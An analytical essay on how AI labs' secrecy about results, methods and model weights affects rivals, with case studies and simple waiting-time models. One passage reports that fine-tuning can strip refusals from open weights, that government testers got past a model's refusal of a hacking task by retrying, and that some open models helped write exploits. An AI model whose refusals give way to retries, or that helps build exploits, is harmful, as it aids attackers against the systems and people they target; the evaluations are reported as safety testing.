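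A research effort is hard to hide because people talk. A journalist apparently described OpenAI's picture generator DALL-E, or early work on it, eleven months before the company announced it. But competitors who hear about an effort learn only that someone thinks the idea is worth trying, and many such ideas fail.

A lab that hides its failed results leaves its rivals to repeat the failures. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Google DeepMind held back research showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

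### Why the result may matter more than the recipe

Suppose a rival would take *w* months to back an idea of its own accord, *r* months to work out the recipe and *t* months to train the model. Its wait then depends on what the first lab discloses:

| The first lab discloses | The rival's wait |
|---|---|
| the result and the recipe | *t* |
| the result only | *r* + *t* |
| neither | *w* + *r* + *t* |

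A lab that publishes a result but hides the recipe delays rivals by *r*, the time they need to make the idea work. Hiding the result as well adds *w*, the time they need to choose the right idea. The result is the more valuable secret whenever *w* is longer than *r*.

Labs have more ideas than compute to test them with, so learning which idea works often helps a lab even if the method isn't published. Suppose a lab has five equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs four months to test each. If it tests them one at a time, it reaches the right one on the third attempt on average, after 12 months. If a competitor has already shown which idea works, the lab can start with that one and finish in four months, saving eight. If the competitor also publishes the method, the lab might need only three months, saving one more.

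Epoch AI compares a lab's breakthrough to the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. Other labs realise that they can do it too and pour effort into catching up. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an essay written after the release of GPT-4, praises DeepMind for publicising its achievements less than it once had. The essay suggests that DeepMind did this deliberately to avoid making advanced AI look attractive, and that doing so probably weakened its position in the race.

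The argument fails when everyone already believes in the idea. Every lab today already believes that larger models are worth training, so *w* is close to zero and only the details are worth hiding. The argument also fails when the result gives no clue to the method. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer design. If they had published only their better translation scores, competitors would have known that Google had found something but not what it was. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, so keeping the design secret might have delayed the frontier itself. Google might well make a different choice today. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

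### GPT-3 as a historical case

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier carried out for Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3, then its largest language model, in a May 2020 paper.

Cottier counted a model as comparable only if it was a dense network (one that uses all its weights for every piece of text) trained to predict what comes next. Its training also had to use at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. He chose compute over test scores partly because scores are hard to compare across languages. He found nine such models developed before May 2022, including DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. He also studied nine models in detail, a different set that included GPT-3 itself and two weaker models that interested him for other reasons. He set the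 definition partly to include the models he considered most relevant, so neither set is a random sample.

Google and DeepMind already had the compute, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's judgement, they hadn't realised how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Once they knew about GPT-3, they built similar models. The other organisations mainly lacked compute, and after that the expertise to train a network of this size. Cottier put OpenAI's total spending on compute for GPT-3 at $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. He estimated that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times.

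So knowing the result mattered most to the labs that could act on it. GPT-3's rise to fame supports this. OpenAI wrote the paper in a deliberately dull style and published it without the usual blog post, and few people searched for GPT-3 for about six weeks. Interest rose sharply in mid-July, when users with early access began posting examples of what it could do, such as writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models.

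His estimates for the details of the recipe were much smaller. OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings, and he estimates that this saves anyone copying the model about 8 per cent of the compute. Using those settings shortened a project at EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by two weeks. But these figures understate the value of the whole recipe. OpenAI had published most of it, so they measure only what the last few details were worth to groups that already had the rest.

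Cottier estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published, it would have taken about six months (90 per cent range: 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it. This is roughly his estimate of *w*, and it is a guess informed by interviews and trends. He warns that many of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten and that he generalises from a few cases in one field.

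Cottier also found that labs had already delayed publishing. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have had the paper ready four months sooner. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but published the paper a year later, about nine months after it could have. Both labs seem to have waited partly to keep others from getting a powerful model too soon. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

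His other figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-3. If nobody else would have had the insight until around November 2020, publishing the paper in May instead of January delayed rivals by about four months. The true delay may be shorter, because OpenAI published the scaling laws in January anyway, and an attentive rival could have drawn the same conclusion from them. Most seem to have waited for GPT-3, which suggests that a demonstration persuades people more than a graph.

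The delay in publishing Gopher also made DeepMind look further behind OpenAI than it was. DeepMind had Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but anyone going by publication dates would have thought it took 19 months.

### How the forecast of secrecy turned out

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers at the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average publish less than in the previous three years. He expected them to become more secretive as their models improved because they would want to keep their lead, protect commercial secrets, avoid regulation and limit misuse.

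He seems to have been right. OpenAI did not publish the methods behind o1. Google DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, as the Financial Times first reported in April 2025. Researchers often have to convince several colleagues before they can publish, according to Slashdot's extract from that report. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The direction isn't in much doubt, though a strict test of the forecast would compare what each lab disclosed about each major model before and after 2022.

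Cottier also expected groups that favour openness to react, and this happened too. Chinese developers now publish many of the methods that the leading American labs keep secret.

An embargo holds a competitor back only until it learns the method another way. Peers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a peer will often have found the method, or hired someone who knows it, before a six-month embargo ends. A follower hires fewer people who know the method and is more likely to wait the full six months.

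People inside the industry disagree about whether secrecy slows AI progress. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, listed the retreat from open research among the things holding AI back. Hassabis called the retreat a shame but understandable, and didn't say how much he thought it mattered. Staff at the leading labs had tended to tell Albergotti the opposite, saying researchers change jobs so quickly that the labs might as well publish.

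Both could be right. Staff at a few rich labs in the same city may hear about every important trick while researchers elsewhere don't, so the field loses whatever those researchers would have added. In that case, secrecy barely affects the next model but delays the next big idea, and that delay is harder to notice.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show

OpenAI's o1 comes closest to a test of what happens when a lab reveals a result without publishing the method. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but not how. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. R1 came close to o1 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

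OpenAI's secrecy about the recipe delayed DeepSeek by at most those four months, and probably by less, because DeepSeek would have needed time to train R1 even with OpenAI's instructions. If training and testing took three months, as Epoch AI assumes for a follower's run, the secrecy caused about one month of delay. DeepSeek also built R1 on V3, which it released only in December 2024, so it may have been waiting for its own base model rather than for the recipe.

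OpenAI's silence about the result may have delayed competitors much more. Buck recalls that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. If DeepSeek began serious work on reasoning only when it saw o1, the secrecy delayed it by most of that time. That assumption is doubtful, though, because DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024, well before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1.

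This case is imperfect evidence because competitors could also study o1's answers, although OpenAI hid the full reasoning behind them. DeepSeek also may not have been the first to catch up. Epoch AI repeats hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed, since two weeks is hardly enough time to start from nothing.

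DeepSeek's publication of the R1 recipe mattered most to labs that could not have worked it out themselves. A recipe stays secret only as long as every lab that has worked it out keeps quiet, and the first to publish may be a lab that gains nothing from secrecy. Labs behind the leader often have reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers and reducing the leader's advantage.

### AlphaFold 2

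DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold 2 is a similar case from another field. DeepMind showed its results at a scientific competition in late November 2020. Outsiders learned roughly how the system was built, but not its exact design, how DeepMind had trained it or which innovations mattered most. A small academic team set out to match it and published a paper on its own system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind's paper came out.

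RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a measure of how well a predicted protein shape fits the real one, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, by Epoch AI's reading of the published charts. Biologists who needed only a rough shape could use RoseTTAFold as a substitute from July 2021, but those who needed AlphaFold 2's accuracy had to wait for DeepMind to publish.

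DeepMind did so on the same day, which ended the experiment. Nobody knows how long the academics would have taken to close the last ten points, and the missing details may have been the hardest part. Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the time needed to replicate most of the capability, but only a lower limit for replicating all of it.

Compute was much less of an obstacle than with GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the team used 64 chips for four weeks, roughly half the compute that AlphaFold 2 needed. When almost any good laboratory can afford the training run, not knowing the method is the main obstacle to repeating it. Cottier makes the same point about language models, arguing that secrecy about methods will matter more if the compute for a given capability gets cheaper while labs keep their models closed.

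### What each case dates

The three histories are easy to misread, because each contains several dates.

| | Developer had it | Outsiders saw the result | Another group came close or did better | Someone published the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about October 2019 | May 2020 | December 2020 (Gopher) | May 2020, for the most part |
| AlphaFold 2 | by November 2020 | November 2020 | July 2021 (RoseTTAFold) | July 2021 |
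| o1 | about November 2023 | September 2024 | January 2025 (R1) | January 2025, by DeepSeek |

The others needed between four and eight months after disclosure to replicate the systems. For both GPT-3 and o1, that was about 14 months after the developer had the system. The time from disclosure estimates how long replication takes once rivals know that something works. The 14-month figure also includes the time before rivals knew, when some of them might already have been working on the same idea.

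None of the three cases shows how long a rival would have taken to reach the result on its own, because the rivals had all seen it before they finished. The Chinchilla scaling laws may be a case of independent discovery, since people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published. But OpenAI and Anthropic may not have discovered them separately, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

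### How knowledge gets out anyway

The most obvious way for unpublished methods to reach competitors is through staff who leave. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work, finds that 60 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to three rivals. Anthropic took 25 per cent, Meta 21 and OpenAI 14, according to Nolan. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind.

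Secrecy may speed up these departures. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's hiring position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and the company's researchers think the rules may have weakened its appeal to people who want to do science in public. A lab that kept its methods out of papers would then lose them through departing staff. The evidence for this is weak, however. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023 to 2 to 1 in the summer of 2026, but present and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the exits, including large cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public.

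It is also hard to tell how much of a lab's recipe a departing employee takes with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of firms in general, finds that companies updated their products faster when they had hired AI staff from employers with flat hierarchies and a habit of experimenting. The recruits may have brought useful knowledge, or such employers may just produce good engineers.

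Staff moves probably help peers more than followers. Most of the people Zeki counts as leaving DeepMind went to companies that could already afford them, and Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. Exceptions include the staff who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral.

Unpublished methods may also spread through suppliers, though the evidence for this is thin. A company that sells training data or reinforcement learning environments learns what a leading lab wants to teach its models. When it later sells the same products to other labs, it reveals part of the leading lab's training method and where that lab has been spending its money.

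Epoch AI stresses that these routes run in both directions. OpenAI and Google could read DeepSeek's paper on R1 as easily as anyone, and a lab with ten times the compute can often do more with a new method than the lab that published it. A leading lab that stops publishing keeps its own methods from competitors while still learning from theirs. So one lab's decision to stop publishing does little to delay the frontier, and may bring it forward slightly if it protects the lab's revenue. If every lab stopped, the delay would be greater, because each would have to discover everything for itself.

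Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when others working on similar technology increase their research by 10 per cent. It concludes that these gains are real but too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### How much a firm's own methods are worth

If secret recipes were very valuable, models from different developers should perform very differently for the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

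$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the model's score as a fraction and *c* is its training compute. *δ* represents progress shared by the whole field, *ν* the developer's lasting advantage, and *ε* anything specific to the model. The researchers then converted each term into the extra compute that would have had the same effect.

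Shared progress over about a year and a half had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 60 times as efficiently. But efficiency also differed within companies, by a factor of 41 between the most and least efficient tenths of a company's models.

The next table splits two comparisons into parts, measured as changes in the left-hand side of the equation. The first compares the best model in the early data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the late data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second compares an early model with a much smaller later one that scored about the same.

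| Source of the change | Best early model to best late model | Early model to small, efficient one |
|---|---|---|
| compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| the developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, and the developer's own methods account for very little. Below the frontier, those methods helped a later developer reach the same score with about a fiftieth of the compute. Based on these figures, a lab that keeps its methods secret does little to stop a peer from reaching the frontier, but it may keep trailing labs and small companies from matching older models with little compute.

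The study can't settle the matter, for three reasons. First, it leaves out reasoning models, the clearest recent case of a new method beating scale. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten such models they had data for, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the frontier. Second, they relied on outside estimates of the compute behind many proprietary models. Third, they estimate that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the estimate is so imprecise that OpenAI may have no advantage.

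The most serious difficulty is that neither term measures secrecy. A developer's advantage includes good engineers, good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, none of which competitors could get from a paper. Shared progress includes everything that spread, whether through papers, through staff or because several labs had the same idea. Still, the 7.5-fold gain puts a rough upper limit on what secrecy could achieve. A follower that received none of that gain and invented nothing itself would need almost three doublings of its compute to make up the difference, which would take about 17 months if its compute doubled every six months. Any real follower would need less time, because it would invent something itself and eventually hear about the rest.

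### Would others have got there anyway?

Some people think large language models or reasoning models would have come years later without OpenAI's demonstrations. They argue that research follows fashion, so an unfashionable idea can go undeveloped for a long time. Many academics doubted the scaling laws when OpenAI published them. They also argue that a few people often do the decisive work against general opinion, and that nobody else might have done it if those people had retired early. Before o1, many researchers had experimented with reinforcement learning on written reasoning, but the labs spent heavily on it only after OpenAI had shown a working model. One estimate from this side is that advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped.

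Others point to multiple discovery, which is common and occurs when several people make the same advance at about the same time. DeepMind had begun to enlarge its language models before GPT-3 appeared, and a researcher who worked on them told Cottier only that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Other groups were training larger models every few months. Cottier extrapolated from the growth of training compute and drew on one expert's opinion to estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months (range 5 to 17) earlier than people in the field would have expected. DeepSeek's early work on GRPO and the rumour about Anthropic suggest that reasoning models were also close at hand.

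The evidence suggests that losing any one demonstration would have delayed the field by months rather than years. The shorter estimates at least start from dated events, while the longer ones rest on general impressions of how research works. But the delays could add up to years for a lab that made several demonstrations. If GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 each brought the field forward by six months, the field might now be a year and a half behind without OpenAI. The gap would probably be smaller, because other labs grew more willing to gamble on large models over time.

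That willingness also makes the past a doubtful guide. In 2020 only a few organisations could have trained GPT-3, and most of them didn't see the point. Now several rich labs have thousands of researchers working on the same problems, so an idea that one lab hides is more likely to occur to another. A lab can probably still delay its rivals by hiding a result that would surprise them, but hiding one they already expect won't delay them much.

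The labs' own records could settle much of the dispute by showing whether each lab first trained a working reasoning model before or after o1 appeared in September 2024, and when. The demonstration mattered if a lab's spending on reasoning jumped within weeks of o1's appearance, but probably didn't if spending had been climbing since the spring. For language models, the equivalent evidence is the date when Google and DeepMind approved the compute for their first models on GPT-3's scale.

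A broader test would take the methods that one lab had discovered and kept secret, and count how many its rivals had found before they could have learned of them from a paper, product or new recruit. A high share would mean that not publishing delays rivals only a little. No lab has published a list of such methods, and each has a commercial reason not to.

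## Not releasing model weights

A published method lets other labs build their own model, whereas published weights give them a finished one. Keeping weights private doesn't limit what the lab itself can do, so this restraint barely affects the frontier. It mainly affects who else gets the capability, what they can do with it, and whether anyone can later take it away.

### What a copy allows and a hosted service doesn't

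Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can train the model further on their own examples, perhaps to teach it a company's codebase or a hospital's terminology. Developers do this on a large scale. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

Someone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without showing the requests to anyone else. This mattered after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Commey, Hugging Face's response team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The team then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

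Releasing a model's weights lets attackers remove its safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can often undo that easily. Once the developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or recall it. Some open models need little tampering. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, testers at AISI got round the refusal by trying again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and simulated attacks without objection when the British and American government institutes tested it.

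These differences limit what can serve as a substitute. A programmer who wanted Mythos Preview's help could make do with GPT-5.5 as a hosted service. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards or run it on a network with no outside connection needs another lab's weights.

### One publisher is enough

A company that sells a hosted service replaces a rival's withheld service only for the customers it accepts. Published weights are available to everyone at once, including people the publisher would have turned away. Anyone can copy them, whether they first came from a lab, a thief or a careless partner. People who need weights therefore have to wait only until someone, anywhere, releases a good enough model.

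Suppose five labs can build a model of the required standard, and each publishes one every 20 months on average, at unpredictable times. Together they publish five models in 20 months on average, so the expected wait for the next one is 4 months. (This is the earlier formula for competing channels, with each lab as a channel.) If one lab stops publishing, the other four publish one every 5 months on average, so that lab's restraint adds one month to the expected wait.

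That month is an average of two cases. Four times out of five, another lab would have published first anyway, so the restraint causes no delay. One time in five, the lab that stopped would have been next, and the public waits another five months on average. So a lab that withholds a finished model it would otherwise publish today causes an average delay of five months, even though a general policy of not publishing adds only one.

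The effect of one lab's restraint grows quickly as the number of publishers falls:

| Labs that publish | Expected wait | Expected wait if one stops | Added by its restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 months | 2.2 months | 0.2 months |
| 5 | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 6.7 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 20 months | no end in sight | everything |

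The result for five labs doesn't depend much on the assumption of random timing. If the labs took turns, with one of them releasing weights exactly every four months, the average wait from a random day would be 2 months. If one lab dropped out and the others kept to their schedule, it would be 2.8 months.

The expected wait of 4 months assumes that the labs decide separately. If four of the five were in one country and its government told them all to stop releasing weights, the expected wait would rise to 20 months.

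### When no publisher has the capability

The example counts only labs that can build the model and are willing to publish it. If only one lab has the capability, its restraint is fully effective until another lab catches up. If the second lab also keeps its weights private, people who need a copy still can't get one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a test of network attacks within weeks, but it is available only as a service, because OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its flagship models either. The analysis of Chinese models discussed earlier put them about 11 months behind Mythos Preview on their existing trend. If that is right, and the first Chinese lab to reach that level publishes its model's weights, people who need the weights will wait until about March 2027.

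Restraint on releasing weights is fragile because it works only if every lab with the capability takes part. Ten labs together can keep a capability closed for years, but either Anthropic or OpenAI could end the wait for an open version by publishing its own weights.

Whether withheld weights get replaced depends heavily on whether someone else is willing to publish a comparable model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, releasing progressively larger versions in stages. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own replication of the largest version that August, before OpenAI released the original in November. The students had no commercial reason to keep their model private, and the compute was cheap enough for a small team.

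GPT-3 was much more expensive to build, and OpenAI never published its weights. DeepMind matched its capability with Gopher, which was ready seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't release those weights either. Researchers had to wait until May 2022, two years after the paper, for Meta's OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, and Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them.

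### How far open models trail

As long as the leading labs keep their best weights private, anyone who wants a downloadable equivalent has to wait for the labs that publish weights to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models by three months on average since January 2023. Its later estimate, for early 2026, was four months.

Other tests give different lags. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes one on cyber skills and another on how well models interpret photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index.

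| Test | Open models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability (ECI) | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Cyber tasks | released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
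| Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly | best available, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated multi-step attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

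AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other capabilities or predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's results suggest the caution was justified. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a new standard for open models but was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

The true lag is probably longer than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

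A model well behind the frontier can still be good enough for a particular purpose. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to exploit published fixes before users receive them doesn't need Mythos Preview's weights.

Whether a lagging model eventually becomes good enough depends on whether the capability has a ceiling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier lab, whose effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year, with a developer on a fixed budget, whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor *a* because chips and methods improve for everyone. If *P* is performance as a function of compute and both start from *C*<sub>0</sub>, the gap after *t* years is

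$$P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)$$

If *P* has a maximum, as the share of correct answers on a test does, both developers approach it and the gap shrinks to zero. If *P* rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is proportional to *t*(log *b* − log *a*), which keeps growing. A programmer who needs a reliable answer to an hour-long task will eventually find either model good enough, but one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will always prefer the frontier model. Keeping weights private therefore gives only a temporary advantage on tasks that a model can master completely, but it can preserve a lasting one where better performance is always worth more.

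### Meta's change of policy

Meta was once the best-known publisher of open weights, and its argument for releasing them was partly commercial. Commey recounts that Meta said developers could run Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using GPT-4o. Meta also acknowledged that it would benefit from having a widely used family of models. It published Llama weights through 2025. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without releasing the weights.

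Meta had lost the lead among publishers of open weights before it changed its policy. If open weights had depended on Meta, their lag behind closed models should have grown sharply. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Llama's 405-billion-parameter version matched GPT-4 on an unusual set of machine-learning problems more than a year after GPT-4 came out. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed o1 by only four months.

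Chinese labs kept publishing weights after Meta stopped. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 twelve days after Meta released Muse Spark, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Each was among the strongest open models when it came out. The French company Mistral has published weights since 2023, but the models that set the record for open models in these comparisons are Chinese.

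Meta's choice probably still made a difference. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. If Meta had published its weights, Muse Spark would probably have been the best open model, though its margin of error overlaps with Kimi K2.6's.

Competitors probably took between ten and sixteen weeks to replace Muse Spark's weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3 110 days after Meta introduced Muse Spark. Judging by its lag on the ECI, Kimi K3 was level with the frontier of February or early March, which was slightly above Muse Spark. GLM-5.2 may have been an adequate substitute as early as mid-June, after about ten weeks. It matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-5.4 scores one point higher than Muse Spark on the ECI.

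Epoch AI's figures show a slightly longer lag after Meta's change, but they are weak evidence that the lag grew. The average gap rose from about 7 ECI points to 8, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk.

Meta's decision not to release Muse Spark's weights can explain at most part of the rise in the average lag from three months to four, and a rise this small could also be chance. Epoch AI's second period began in January, and Muse Spark came out more than three months later, so the decision could have affected only the last third of the period. Muse Spark led Kimi K2.6 by 3.5 points, which is worth about two months of progress, judging by Epoch AI's finding that 8 points corresponded to a lag of four to six months. Shortening the lag by two months for a third of the period would have lowered the average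 by less than a month, which is most of the rise.

Meta later published weights again, for a model called Muse Glimmer. A company can publish some weights while still withholding those of its best model. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, and the open model scores nine points lower than GPT-5. In the November rankings discussed earlier, Meta's best model was still ahead of the best Chinese one. If Meta had published that model's weights, it could have set a new record for open-weight models.

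Commercial interest may lead today's publishers to close their models too. Xu and colleagues analyze a developer whose customers get better at adapting its model the longer they use it. Openness encourages customers to start but also makes it easier for them to move to a rival later. When customers learn little that ties them to the model, the developer does best by being fully open. As their experience becomes more valuable, the developer first restricts openness to keep them from leaving, then opens up again once their experience alone is enough to hold them. The analysis leaves out safety and national policy, so it can't explain Meta's decision by itself, but it is a good reason not to treat the number of publishers as fixed. Alibaba, one of the most prolific publishers, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service.

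If the Chinese labs all stopped releasing weights, it would matter far more than Meta's retreat did, because they now release the most capable open models. The US government can't make them stop. As Commey points out, American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't prevent a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained. The Chinese government could order the labs to stop, though its stated policy is to promote open-source AI abroad.

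### Who has to wait

Keeping weights private delays some people more than others, because some have other ways to get the capability. Commey's model compares sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, with the many defenders who protect their own systems. The attackers have options, such as theft and distillation, that a defender like a small hospital usually lacks.

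Let λ be the rate at which a group acquires a substitute, as before, and let ρ be a discount rate that makes access this year worth more than access later. The expected value of a group's access over time is then proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

This fraction rises with λ, so withholding gives an advantage to whichever side, attackers or defenders, finds substitutes faster. In Commey's main example, attackers acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, defenders at 0.70, and ρ is 0.35. Attackers then get 73 per cent of the value they would have had from immediate access, and defenders get 67 per cent.

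The rates also show whom publication would help most. After one year of withholding:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one | Chance that only publication would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers with no other route | unlimited | 0% | 100% |

Withholding model weights causes the longest delays for people who have no other way to get a similar model. They include small hospitals, but also amateurs who would misuse a model only if it were free and easy to download.

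All these rates are assumptions, and the attackers' rate could instead be lower than the defenders'. If the rates were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' chances as to the defenders'.

The model also treats the two groups' waits as independent, which fits theft and distillation but not a foreign lab's release. When Moonshot publishes a model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Suppose attackers need 12 months on average through private routes and defenders need 24. If open releases also arrive every 5 months on average, the attackers' expected wait falls to 3.5 months and the defenders' to 4.1, so the attackers' advantage shrinks from a year to under three weeks. If other labs keep publishing at that rate, a single lab's decision to withhold can't give attackers much of an advantage.

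The two groups won't always benefit equally from a foreign release, because some legitimate users face requirements that criminals don't. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from its federal government's systems in 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and a downloaded file doesn't come with one.

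### A head start for defenders

A lab can also give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. Project Glasswing resembled the first step. A flaw remains open until somebody has written, tested and installed the fix, so early access gives defenders a real head start only if their protection is in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the lab publishes the weights.

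If defenders complete this work at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the lab publishes after a period τ, the chance that the defenders finish first is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the lab never published. The expression in brackets accounts for the deadline. In Commey's main example μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average, and λ is again 0.95.

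| Length of the head start | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 12 months | 70% |
| no publication at all | 72% |

Extending the head start from six months to twelve raises its chance of success by only ten percentage points, and waiting forever adds two more. After the first six months, speeding up the defenders' work would help more. When defenders are slow, the length of the head start can be a very poor guide to success. If they need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

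The formula describes one representative defender, but a real programme protects some organisations and leaves out others. A bank that fixes its systems in three months doesn't protect a water company that never received the model.

### Why none of this shows that publishing is better

Withholding weights can hurt defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at, but Commey rejects this as an argument for open weights. Whether publication does more good than harm also depends on how much damage each group can do, how many casual attackers it adds, how much defenders achieve with the model, and how much it matters that nobody can recall it. Even if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, publication can still be worse if it helps thousands of people who had no other way to get a capable model.

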